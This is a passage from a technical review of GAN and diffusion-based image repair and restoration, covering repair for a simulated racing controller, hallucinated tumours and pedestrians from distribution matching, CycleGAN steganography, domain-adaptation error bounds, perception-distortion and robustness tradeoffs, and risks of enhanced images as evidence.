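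In configuration A, the repair models trained on clean images, darkness, salt-and-pepper noise and rain, with fog and snow kept back for testing. One CycleGAN trained on unpaired images. Another had a clean image $y$ for every corrupted image $\hat{y}$, which allowed the researchers to add a controller loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} = \|h(y) - h(r(\hat{y}))\|_1$$

This loss is low when the controller steers and accelerates on the repaired image as it would on the clean one. They trained a second controller on clean images and images with the same three corruptions, and tested it with and without repair. The table gives the errors in metres, as reported in March 2025. A July revision changed the paper's title to *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Control*.

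| Condition | Original controller, no repair | Original, paired CycleGAN | Original, unpaired CycleGAN | Second controller, no repair | Second, same paired CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.545 | 1.242 | 1.611 | 1.410 | 1.519 |
| Darkness | 3.062 | 1.353 | 1.499 | 1.627 | 1.392 |
| Salt and pepper | 1.571 | 1.345 | 2.559 | 1.469 | 2.234 |
| Rain | 2.257 | 1.392 | 1.424 | 1.520 | 1.396 |
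| Fog (not in training) | 1.135 | 1.087 | 1.178 | 2.338 | 2.347 |
| Snow (not in training) | 2.118 | 1.833 | 1.965 | 2.250 | 2.364 |
| All six | 2.045 | 1.394 | 1.764 | 1.810 | 1.927 |

The best repair cut the overall error from 2.045 m to 1.394 m. About four-fifths of the reduction in squared error came from darkness and rain, both of which were in the repair model's training data. The gains in fog and snow were much smaller.

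These results all come from a simulator, and the table gives no intervals. Without repair, the original controller stayed 0.41 m closer to the centre line in fog than on clean images. There is no obvious reason why fog should help, so the difference may be due to chance. If chance can produce a difference that large, only the gains in darkness and rain are convincing.

The unpaired CycleGAN raised the error on salt-and-pepper noise from 1.571 m to 2.559 m, although its training images included that noise. Repair could also fail when a different controller used the repaired images. With the second controller, the best repair model gave an overall error of 1.927 m, slightly worse than with no repair. It still reduced the error in darkness and rain, but it greatly increased the error on salt-and-pepper noise.

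Training a repair model for the second controller did not reliably solve this. In configuration A, it lowered that controller's error from 1.810 m to 1.745 m, but in configuration B, where fog replaced rain in the training data, the error rose from 1.684 m to 2.289 m. The controller loss also had mixed effects on pix2pix with the original controller. It raised the error from 1.605 m to 1.951 m in configuration A and lowered it from 2.013 m to 1.656 m in configuration B. Sobolewski and colleagues conclude that the controller loss significantly improves repair, but their table supports this mainly for CycleGAN with the original controller. Their system repairs every frame, including clean ones, and they plan to add a detector to determine when repair is needed.

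In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested learned image repair on a real robot arm, without a GAN. Their repair model has several specialised decoders and a small network that picks one for each frame. They trained it on robot demonstrations paired with synthetically corrupted copies. On two tasks, placing a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster, the arm succeeded every time with clean images, but at most 10% of the time with artificial motion blur or in real dim light with added noise. Repair raised the success rate in these conditions to between 75% and 95%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so a result of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%, but the gain is too large to be chance.

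In simulation, their model also learned to blank out everything except the robot's body and the objects in its task, which gave the largest gain of any component. Removing a distracting background is sensible, but the model would presumably also blank out an unexpected object that mattered.

### Why matching distributions changes content

An unpaired translator is trained without a correct output for each input image, and its target images may differ from the inputs in more than lighting or weather.

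Suppose that engineers want to turn night frames into day frames. They recorded the night frames in a city centre, where 30% show a pedestrian, and the day frames mostly in suburbs, where 10% do. Let $a$ be the share of all night frames from which the translator removes the pedestrians, and $b$ the share in which it invents one. To match the day frames exactly, it must satisfy

$$0.30 - a + b = 0.10, \quad\text{so}\quad a = 0.20 + b \geq 0.20.$$

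It therefore has to remove the pedestrians from at least 20% of all frames, or two-thirds of the frames that contain them. If the shares were reversed, it would have to add pedestrians to at least 20% of all frames.

Training against the discriminator encourages this removal. If a translator changed the lighting perfectly and kept every pedestrian, pedestrian images would be three times as common in its output as in the day collection. By the formula for $D^*$, they would score 0.25, and images without pedestrians would score about 0.56. The generator could therefore lower its loss by making its pedestrian images look like empty streets. Keeping all the pedestrians would leave its objective about 0.065 above the minimum, more than ninety times the increase from dropping the rare cyclists in the earlier example.

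Only the shares of pedestrians in the two training collections matter. After training, the translator applies the same function to every frame, so it may keep removing pedestrians wherever the car drives. Engineers could balance the collections, but they would need labels or a reliable detector to count the pedestrians, and they could not balance for things they hadn't thought of.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated the effect with brain tumours. They translated synthetic MRI slices from one scan type, Flair, to another, T1. For CycleGAN, they kept the share of input slices with a tumour at half and varied the share of target slices with one from 0% to 100%, in eleven levels. They also trained a conditional GAN and a model with only an L1 pixel loss at each level, for 33 models in all. They used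 a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translations of 300 test slices.

The classifier found tumours in a larger share of CycleGAN's translations as the share of target images with tumours rose. A model trained only on healthy target slices removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and one trained only on slices with tumours added them to healthy scans. The classifier's results varied less for the conditional GAN and least for the L1 model. The L1 model clearly failed when it had to translate a tumour after training on none. After training only on slices with tumours, it could still translate healthy slices, probably because each training slice also contained healthy tissue.

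The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its percentages are rough. The comparison between methods is also not quite fair, because CycleGAN trained on mismatched collections, while the two paired models always had the same share of tumours on both sides. The paired models' better results may owe as much to the data as to the loss. Still, the example images clearly show tumours appearing, disappearing, and growing or shrinking, even where the classifier was right. Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to make diagnoses from translated images, but don't object to using them to train other models.

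### Why the round trip does not protect the content

CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss seems designed to keep the translator from removing a pedestrian, because the return generator should be unable to put the pedestrian back in the same place. But it may be able to do so if the translator has hidden the necessary information in the image.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such hidden information in a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet the return generator reproduced the dots exactly. Increasing the local contrast of generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

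Adding noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 to the generated maps changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression also ruined the reconstruction, but disturbances that varied slowly across the image had little effect. The hidden information about the photograph was therefore mostly in faint, fine-grained detail, not in the visible roads and buildings.

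Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a plain map cannot contain enough information to recover a particular one. But the cycle-consistency loss penalises failure to recover the photograph, and the discriminator penalises maps that look abnormal. A translator can satisfy both constraints by hiding the missing details in the map as a faint code. In the same way, a translator could remove a pedestrian from an image, hide the person's appearance in the road surface, and keep the cycle-consistency loss low. A recogniser that had never learned the code would presumably classify the road as empty.

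*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a separate reconstruction loss for annotated areas such as tumours. This should help if the loss compares the translated area with a correct target. If it only compares the original area with the same area after translation there and back, the network can satisfy it by hiding a code in the translated image. Xu and colleagues weighted vehicle pixels more heavily in a round-trip loss, but this had little effect on their detector's night score.

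The code can also make a translator fragile. In Chu and colleagues' model, the generator that turned maps into photographs had learned to respond strongly to tiny differences in its input. The researchers could take almost any map and use gradient descent to find changes, too faint to see, that made this generator output a photograph of their choice. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, because the sensitivity helped both generators.

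Night frames usually contain less visible detail than day frames, so a night-to-day translator may learn to rely on hidden detail, as the map-to-photograph generator did. During training, it would receive artificial night images in which the other generator had hidden daytime detail. Real night frames from a car contain sensor noise but no such hidden detail, and the translator might turn some of that noise into visible objects. Chu and colleagues did not test this on driving images. The same mechanism could help explain why Sobolewski and colleagues' unpaired CycleGAN did so badly on salt-and-pepper noise, but nobody has checked.

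Chu and colleagues warn that any loss that passes one network's output through another can let the first exploit weaknesses in the second. The controller loss has this structure. Sobolewski and colleagues noticed fine-grained noise in their repaired images and suggest that the controller relied on such detail and that the repair model had learned to supply it. A controller that relied on other cues would gain less from the repair, which fits the poor result with the second controller.

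### Aligning features instead of images

Engineers can also use adversarial training inside the recogniser. In adversarial domain adaptation, a feature network $g$ converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier $h$ predicts the label from them. A discriminator uses the same features to predict whether the image came from the labelled training domain or the new, unlabelled one. Training adjusts the feature network to make the classifier more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. If this succeeds, day and night images produce similar features, and a classifier trained only on daytime labels should work at night.

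But it has the same problem. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of day images and 30% of night images, and the features of the two domains have exactly the same distribution. The classifier must then predict pedestrians equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. If it predicts pedestrians in 10% of images, it can classify every day image correctly but must misclassify at least 20% of night images. If it predicts them in 20%, it must misclassify at least 10% of each.

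Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit that also covers imperfect alignment. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates in the labelled and the new domain, and let $d_{\text{JS}}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the label distributions $Y$ differ at least as much between the domains as the feature distributions $Z$ do, then

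$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2.$$

Better alignment lowers $d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)$ and so raises the minimum error. For the pedestrian example with perfect alignment, the formula gives a minimum of only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 20 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues say that the bound is not always tight. The theorem still holds if the two domains pass through different transformations, so it also covers a run-time translator that changes only the night frames.

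Equal label shares don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which each domain is a stretch of the number line. Label 1 covers the right half of the labelled domain and the left half of the new one. A simple rule on the original numbers classifies both domains perfectly. Sliding one stretch onto the other aligns them exactly but gives every point opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier that is right in one is wrong in the other. An image translator that consistently swaps vans and trucks causes the same problem. *DIRL* (2020), which proposes a method for transfer from simulation to reality, lists both swapped classes and unequal class shares as limitations of aligning the overall distributions.

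Zhao and colleagues also trained a standard method of this type, DANN, to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits. In four transfers, accuracy in the new domain rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while training accuracy in the labelled domain kept improving. This fits the theory, since digit frequencies differed between the collections, but the plots don't rule out other causes. An engineer with no labels for the new domain would not see the peak and might train well past it.

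A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), describes methods that align features and minimise error on the labelled domain as fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ between the two domains. As its title indicates, it aims to match the distributions class by class instead. Because the new domain has no labels, the method has to estimate how common each class is there.

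### Image generators as perceivers

A user can now ask a large image generator to draw the answer directly, instead of using it to translate a photograph for a recogniser. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, tested this with general-purpose generators that follow text instructions. To segment an object, they asked for a picture with the object in white and everything else in black; to estimate depth, a grey image in which nearer points are brighter; and to count objects, a red dot on each one. Fixed software then converted the pictures into masks, depths and counts.

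The comparison covered 20 models, including specialist recognisers, on 500 images from each of 11 benchmarks. The table gives the best segmentation scores, measured as the average percentage overlap between the predicted and correct masks.

| Images and task | Best specialist | Best general image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, short descriptions (RefCOCO) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Photographs, descriptions that require reasoning (ReasonSeg) | 62.5 | 70.3 |
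| Paintings (DRAM) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Manga (Manga109) | 18.0 | 55.9 |

The generators did best where the images or instructions were unusual for the specialists. The winning specialist in the first row had trained on that benchmark. The generators' training data is mostly undisclosed, but Di and colleagues think it probably didn't include many segmented manga pages. The results suggest that broad training can help with distribution shift, but tests on manga and paintings are weak evidence about how it would help with images taken through a wet windscreen.

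Estimating depth was harder for the generators. On indoor scenes, most of the working ones had relative errors between 11% and 13%, compared with 4.5% for the best specialist. One generator, Qwen-Edit-2511, reached 5.6% indoors and beat the specialists on street scenes, with 8.9% against 10.2%, but its training had included depth estimation. It is also too slow for most uses in a vehicle, processing 1.5 images a minute on one data-centre processor, compared with 828 for the leading depth specialist.

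Some generators also failed to preserve the input. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 produced pictures in the requested format but changed the scene's geometry and, in one case, drew new designs for a set of bottle caps. Other models returned a stylised or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph instead of performing the task. When Di and colleagues asked for surface normals, a colour-coded map of the direction each surface faces, several models produced maps that looked convincing but were entirely wrong.

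Before scoring depth, the researchers adjusted each map's overall brightness scale and offset to fit the correct depth map, which can remove much of the error from a redrawn scene. No such adjustment can correct a mask whose objects have moved by different amounts. If a distant pedestrian is 15 pixels wide and the generator draws the white shape 15 pixels too far to the left, the shape has the right outline but does not overlap the person.

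## Super-resolution and reconstruction: invented detail and sensitivity to small changes

A restoration model can keep every object in its place and still get the detail wrong, because its input doesn't contain all the detail. Enlarging a face photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 512 by 512 means computing 786,432 colour values from 3,072. Shrinking an image by averaging removes any fine pattern that averages to zero within each low-resolution pixel, so the model could add such a pattern to the correct image and the result would still match the input exactly when shrunk.

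Fast MRI has the same problem. The scanner records the strength of different spatial frequencies in the image, and skips many of them to save time. In general, if $x$ is the true image and $y = Ax$ is the measurement, then $x$ and $x+v$ produce the same $y$ for any pattern $v$ with $Av = 0$. A learned restorer has to choose between them based on its training images.

Suppose a dark smudge in a night frame comes from a pedestrian 30% of the time and from empty road 70% of the time. If a pedestrian is coded as 1 and empty road as 0, a restorer trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 0.3, which looks like a faint ghost and has a mean squared error of 0.21. A discriminator can easily classify the ghost as generated, because real photographs contain whole pedestrians or none. An adversarial loss therefore pushes the output towards 0 or 1. Always showing an empty road has an error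 of 0.30, and showing a pedestrian at random 30% of the time has an error of 0.42. Both methods produce realistic images, but with a higher error than the ghost.

### Accuracy against a natural look

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed how general this conflict is. They define distortion as the average difference between a restored image and the true one. They measure naturalness separately, by comparing the whole population of restored images with the population of real ones. If a judge sees equal numbers of both, the best possible rate of correct guesses is

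$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two populations are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Restored images are perfectly natural when even the best judge can only guess. Like FID, this test does not compare each image with its input.

Blau and Michaeli then consider the best naturalness that any restorer can achieve while keeping its distortion at or below $D$:

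$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D$$

A lower value of $P(D)$ means more natural images. $P(D)$ provably never rises as the permitted distortion increases, and for most common distances $d$ the curve is convex. Where it is convex, reducing distortion slightly when it is already near its minimum makes images much less natural, and improving naturalness slightly when it is nearly perfect adds a lot of distortion. The result holds for every distortion measure $\Delta$, including those that compare images by the features of a recognition network, although the conflict tends to be milder for these.

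Perfect naturalness never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a difference of 3 decibels in the units engineers use for image quality. A restorer can stay within this limit by drawing its output at random from the posterior distribution, the distribution of true images given the measurement. In the smudge example, the random draw has an error of 0.42, exactly twice that of the ghost.

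A GAN restorer usually minimizes the training loss $\ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$, and the weight $\lambda$ determines its position on this curve. When Blau and Michaeli raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.3 in a GAN that cleaned noisy pictures of handwritten digits, its outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. They also compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest distortion and the best naturalness. The most natural methods had nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, close to the theoretical ceiling.

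Choosing the single most probable image avoids blur without a GAN, but it can erase objects. Blau and Michaeli's dataset held 54,000 images of digits and 5,400 blank ones. The blanks were all identical, so the blank image was about 5,400 times as probable as any particular digit image. As the noise increased, the most probable image was more often the blank one. A model that restored road images this way might remove people, because images of empty roads vary much less than images with people in them.

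### What restoration can add for a recogniser

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added the error rate of a classifier to this analysis. They proved that no restorer can lower the error of an ideal classifier, meaning one that makes the best possible use of whatever image it receives. If $\epsilon$ is the lowest achievable error rate, then

$$\epsilon(\hat{X}) \geq \epsilon(Y) \geq \epsilon(X)$$

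for the restored image, the measurement and the true image. In the smudge example, the best decision from the measurement is always "no pedestrian", which is wrong 30% of the time. A classifier that accepted whatever the randomly restored image showed would be wrong 42% of the time.

A real recogniser, unlike an ideal one, may do badly on dark images if it was trained on clean ones. Restoration can then help, as it did for Sobolewski and colleagues' racing car in darkness and rain. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed recogniser, stricter limits on distortion or unnaturalness can never reduce the lowest achievable error rate and may raise it. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, which could be zero in some problems.

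Liu and colleagues recommend that engineers who can simulate the degradation skip restoration and train the recogniser on degraded images. For engineers who can't simulate it, they recommend keeping the recogniser fixed and training the restorer to reduce the recogniser's errors. The controller loss in the racing experiments followed the second approach, and the repaired images worked poorly with a different controller.

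### Why one fixed output makes a restorer sensitive

Many GAN restorers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) proved that such a restorer must be very sensitive to small changes in its input if its outputs both look natural and fit the measurement.

They illustrate this with a single number in place of an image. The true value $X$ and the noise $N$ are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The restorer receives $Y = X + N$, which has variance 2. For a given measurement $y$, the true value is scattered around $y/2$ with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

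The table compares three restorers, where $R$ is a random number with variance 1/2 that is independent of everything else. The $W$ column gives the Wasserstein distance between the pairs (output, measurement) and (truth, measurement), which is roughly how far the points of one population would have to move to turn it into the other.

| Restorer | Variance of output (truth: 1) | Mean squared error | $W$ | Slope |
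|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y/2$, the best average guess | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| $Y/\sqrt{2}$, rescaled | 1 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| $Y/2 + R$, a random draw | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 for a fixed $R$ |

The best average guess varies too little, which corresponds to blur in an image. Rescaling it to $Y/\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly the right distribution of outputs at a small cost in error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates a formula for this cost. If the most accurate restorer has squared error $D^*$ and its outputs lie at Wasserstein distance $P^*$ from the real distribution, the lowest error at distance $P$ is

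$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here $D^* = 0.5$ and $P^* = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$, so a perfectly natural output has a mean squared error of at least $0.5 + 0.29^2 \approx 0.59$. The rescaled guess achieves this minimum and has a slope of only 0.71, so it seems to be accurate, natural and stable at once.

Its outputs do not fit the measurements, however. The rescaled guess is perfectly correlated with $Y$, whereas the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.71. Subtracting the output from the measurement should leave the noise, with a standard deviation of 1. Instead it leaves $0.29Y$, which has a standard deviation of 0.41 and rises and falls with the output. The output therefore includes part of the noise. As the table shows, correcting the variance brought the pairs no closer to the true ones.

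The rescaled guess is also least accurate for extreme measurements. Ohayon and colleagues derive its squared error at a given $y$, which in this case is about $0.5 + 0.043y^2$. For the about 1.6% of measurements with $|y| > 3.4$, the rescaled guess is less accurate than the random draw, although its average error is much lower.

To imitate the true pairs, the outputs for measurements near any $y$ have to be scattered around $y/2$. A deterministic restorer has no random input, so it can only produce this scatter by swinging up and down rapidly as $y$ changes. If it rose by 2 and fell by 2 within every 0.01 of $y$, its average steepness would be 400. Ohayon and colleagues trained a small network on this problem with only a conditional GAN loss, and its plotted output zigzagged. Penalizing changes in output under small input noise smoothed the zigzag but moved the network's pairs further from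 the true ones.

The theorem extends this to any degradation from which the true image cannot be recovered exactly. For a deterministic restorer $f$,

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\geq\; \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant. The positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ depend on the restoration problem and on the range of $W$ under consideration, but not on the restorer. As $W$ approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit.

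The proof starts with ambiguous measurements, for which two groups of true images at least a distance $\beta$ apart are both possible. If $W$ is small, most true pairs have a close match among the restorer's pairs. Some measurement $y$ must then have two inputs near it whose outputs resemble true images from different groups. If $\beta = 1$ and all these matches are within 0.01, the two inputs are at most 0.02 apart and their outputs are at least 0.98 apart, so the outputs are at least 49 times as far apart as the inputs.

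Nobody knows the theorem's $m_1$ and $m_2$ for a real camera, and a large Lipschitz constant guarantees only that some pair of inputs is unstable. Ohayon and colleagues therefore measured average sensitivity in 14 super-resolution methods, using 100 photographs and three kinds of degradation. They changed each input pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that changed the output most. They estimated $W$ with a version of FID that compares restored and low-resolution patches jointly.

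The methods whose pairs were closest to the true ones were the most sensitive to small changes, as the theorem predicts. Some methods were both unnatural and sensitive, which the theorem allows because it sets only a lower bound on sensitivity. All the highly natural deterministic methods in this test were GANs, but the theorem makes no assumption about how a restorer was trained.

### An attack on restored faces

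A large change in a restored image is not necessarily a mistake, because the new image may fit the measurement as well as the old one. To find out when such a change could do harm, Ohayon and colleagues passed restored faces to a gender classifier. They shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 by 32 pixels, added noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels, and then enlarged them to 512 by 512 pixels with GFPGAN, a widely used face restorer.

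They then changed each input pixel by up to 16 levels, over 100 steps, so that a classifier would label the restored face as female. The changes were barely visible. They evaluated the results with a different classifier, in case the attack had exploited quirks of the first. It labelled 61.2% of the original photographs as female. For faces restored by GFPGAN, the share was 63.3% before the attack and 72.2% after it. The restored faces had acquired details such as make-up and jewellery.

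The increase of 8.9 percentage points means the label changed for at least 89 faces, about a quarter of those not labelled female before. The share labelled female before the attack, 63.3%, is close to the share in the original photographs, so a test on ordinary inputs would have shown nothing wrong. The attack added invented make-up, but much of the detail in the faces was already invented, and the attack only changed one plausible face into another.

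For comparison, the researchers trained another network, RRDB, with only an L1 pixel loss. Its faces were blurry, but more than 90% of them received the same label as the original photograph. The attack was meant to raise the share labelled female, but that share fell slightly, from 59.1% to 56.9%. An attack meant to make faces look older also affected GFPGAN more than RRDB.

These results fit the theorem, but they don't isolate the effect of the adversarial loss, because GFPGAN and RRDB also have different architectures. The attack was also fairly strong, with changes of up to 16 levels, compared with a standard deviation of 10 for the noise already in the images. The test shows how far an attacker can steer the output, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary sensor noise would change a label.

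### Random outputs and their cost

The theorem does not apply to a restorer that can give different outputs for the same input. In the example with $Y/2 + R$, the random number supplies the scatter, so the restorer can match the true pairs exactly with a slope of only 0.5. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, argue that a lack of randomness causes the sensitivity, rather than GANs as such.

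They prove that if the degradation involves no randomness, a restorer's outputs can be both perfectly natural and fully consistent with its input only if it samples from the posterior distribution. They also trained GANs to fill in missing parts of faces while resisting small input changes. This training made a deterministic GAN's outputs less natural, while a GAN with random input kept its quality and produced more varied outputs.

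Without this training, the random GAN gave almost the same output each time, as pix2pix did, and was sensitive in the same way as a deterministic one.

Even a true posterior sampler has twice the minimum squared error, and its output changes from one run to the next. Doctors usually want a single image that stays the same when they reopen a scan. In the smudge example, a single draw omits the pedestrian 70% of the time even when someone is there. The chance that every draw omits the pedestrian falls to 17% with five draws and 3% with ten. But each draw requires another run of the restorer, and usually of the recogniser too, and a car needs a timely decision.

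Engineers could make the results repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but the restorer would then be deterministic again. With $R$ fixed at 0.5, for example, every output is $Y/2 + 0.5$, which is stable but has the wrong mean and too little variance. They could instead compute the random numbers from the input image with a scrambling function. The outputs would then be repeatable and have the right statistics, but changing one pixel could change the whole output, as the theorem requires.

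The draws also have to be representative. Hyatt and Lee (2021), in *Multi-modal Generative Adversarial Networks Make Realistic and Diverse but Untrustworthy Predictions*, modified BicycleGAN, a translator meant to give several outputs for one input, and found that its outputs were diverse and realistic but did not follow the correct distribution. If a GAN showed the pedestrian in 3% of its draws when the right figure was 30%, there would be a 74% chance that none of ten draws showed the pedestrian. The images would still look varied enough to suggest that the system had covered the possibilities.

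Engineers can also use a deterministic restorer's sensitivity to small input changes to reveal uncertainty in its output. Ohayon and colleagues searched for tiny changes to a blurred face that made GFPGAN's outputs as different as possible from one another. The resulting faces differed in hair texture and apparent gender, yet all seemed to fit the input. The search takes many runs, and their examples are only qualitative.

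### One-pass restorers built on diffusion models

A diffusion model that starts from random noise can give different restorations of the same image. To save time, developers now distil such models by training a network to produce in one pass roughly what the original produced in many. If the distilled network receives only the degraded image, it is deterministic, so the theorem applies however many steps the original model used. If it also receives random noise, it can fall outside the theorem, but only if it has learned to vary its output with the noise.

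Some training losses discourage this. *Fixing the Last Mile* (An, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a large image generator to restore photographs in one pass from a noisy version of the degraded image. Its first training stage combines a squared pixel loss, a perceptual-feature loss and a GAN loss. The squared loss is lowest when the output is the average of the possible images, whatever the added noise, so it rewards the network for ignoring the noise. The GAN loss still rewards sharp detail. Together, the two losses could produce the same sensitivity as in older GAN restorers. Ohayon and colleagues' attack, which uses changes of one brightness level, could test this directly.

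### Medical scans

Restorers trained without an adversarial loss can also be unstable, because high accuracy alone can require sensitivity to small changes. Ohayon and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Gottschling and colleagues showing that if two different images produce almost the same measurement, any restorer that reconstructs both accurately must react strongly to the small difference between the measurements.

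For example, suppose two scans differ only in a small lesion, and the images are a distance of 1 apart but the measurements are only 0.01 apart. If the restorer is within 0.1 of the truth on both, its outputs differ by at least 0.8, so it amplifies the difference at least 80 times. Noise of about 0.01 in the right direction could then make the lesion appear or disappear. A more stable restorer that amplified differences at most 10 times would produce outputs no more than 0.1 apart. Its error would be at least 0.45 on one of the scans, so it might well miss the lesion or add one to a healthy patient's scan.

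Engineers can avoid this instability by accepting lower accuracy in ambiguous cases, or reduce the ambiguity by taking more measurements. But as long as any ambiguity remains, a deterministic restorer whose outputs look natural and are consistent with the measurements will always be sensitive to small changes in its input.

Ohayon and colleagues cite several studies, including *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), in which changes to the input too small to see led to unreasonable changes in the output. They cite similar findings for super-resolution, deblurring, rain removal and denoising. The problem therefore extends beyond medical scans, although a false detail probably matters more in a scan than in an everyday photograph.

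### How restorers do on difficult photographs

In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 354 degraded images. Thirteen were diffusion restorers, three were GANs, two were general image generators, and two aimed mainly at pixel accuracy. Fifty-six people rated the 7,080 results for detail, sharpness, correct structure and overall quality. They rated detail from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much).

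Most models still produced too little detail, with typical scores between −2 and −1. The GANs and the accuracy-focused models never produced too much. Diffusion models came closer to the right amount and had the best overall results, but they sometimes added coarse wrinkles to skin or extra railings to a street. General image generators were less predictable, and in one case moved a pair of shoes to a completely different position.

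These ratings do not rule out invented detail in GAN outputs. More than half of the test images were real degraded photographs with no clean original for comparison, and the raters judged whether detail looked excessive. A restored face with the wrong nose but natural skin could still get a balanced score for detail, and the invented make-up in the GFPGAN experiment might well have done so too. The three GANs were also general restorers, whereas GFPGAN specialises in faces and has learned much more about what they usually contain.

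Image content affected the results in every family of models. Animal fur and cartoons were easy, whereas crowds, small faces, hands, text and printed material often gave unacceptable results. Surveillance footage, low light, motion blur and old film were the hardest kinds of degradation. Several of these difficulties are common in road scenes, where people are often small, badly lit and moving, and signs carry text.

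No single setting worked best on every kind of scene. One configuration of the diffusion restorer DiffBIR scored 2.59 out of 4 on hands and feet and 2.40 on aerial views, while another scored 2.82 on hands and feet but 1.80 on aerial views. Tuning such a model on one kind of scene could make it worse on another.

Automatic quality scores would not reliably reveal this. The best existing metric Yin and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the human ratings. A metric they trained on their own ratings reached 0.66, but on held-out results from the same dataset, so it would probably do worse on new cameras or models. Both figures measure agreement with people's opinions of images, and a recogniser may depend on other details.

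An and colleagues tried to improve the worst regions of restored images with a system that predicts which parts are likely to fail and gives the restorer guidance for them, such as a text description, an outline or a reference photograph. In one example, several competing methods replaced a blurred seal with an unrelated emblem, while theirs followed the reference.

In the main test, on 120 synthetic examples, their method lowered the FID to 63.28, from 81.93 for the best competing method given the same references. But the researchers used the clean original to find a suitable reference, to simulate a user who knows what the region should contain. A car on an unfamiliar street has no such user. It could take references from a map or from earlier frames, but an outdated reference could cause the method to add a sign that is no longer there.

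### Enhanced images as evidence

Police and courts often have to work with small faces in dark surveillance footage, which combines several of the conditions that restorers handle worst. If a blurred face fits 100 people in a city equally well, a restorer may output a sharp face that resembles one of them, but the chance that this person is the right one is still 1 in 100. Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that restoration cannot improve the best possible decision about whether the image shows a particular suspect.

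Enhancement can still help a viewer see information that is present in the original but hard to make out. For instance, removing blur may make a number plate easier to read if the blurred image contains enough information to tell the characters apart. The viewer can't tell whether it did from the sharpened image alone. If slightly different versions of the input produce different characters, the restorer is filling in at least part of the plate from its training data. Getting the same characters each time doesn't rule this out, because a stable restorer can repeat the same wrong character.

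Investigators who search a photo database with an enhanced face run another risk. The software ranks people by how closely they resemble that face, including its invented features, so a close match may reflect an accidental resemblance to those features. Searching with several different restorations would at least show whether the list of candidates depends on the invented detail.

An and colleagues' system can use a reference photograph of a person to guide the restoration of that person's face. This helps with family pictures, but it can make the reasoning circular in an investigation. If investigators supplied a suspect's photograph as the reference, the restored face would tend to resemble the suspect even if the camera had recorded someone else.

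## Scoring how unusual an input is

A generator tends to fill gaps with ordinary content, which is a weakness when restoring images but can help detect anomalies. If a generator can produce only images of healthy tissue, its closest match to a scan of diseased tissue will still look healthy, and the difference between the two images may reveal the disease.

### AnoGAN: finding the closest normal image

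In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) built AnoGAN, a detector of this kind for cross-sectional scans of the retina. They trained an ordinary convolutional GAN on a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 scans of healthy subjects.

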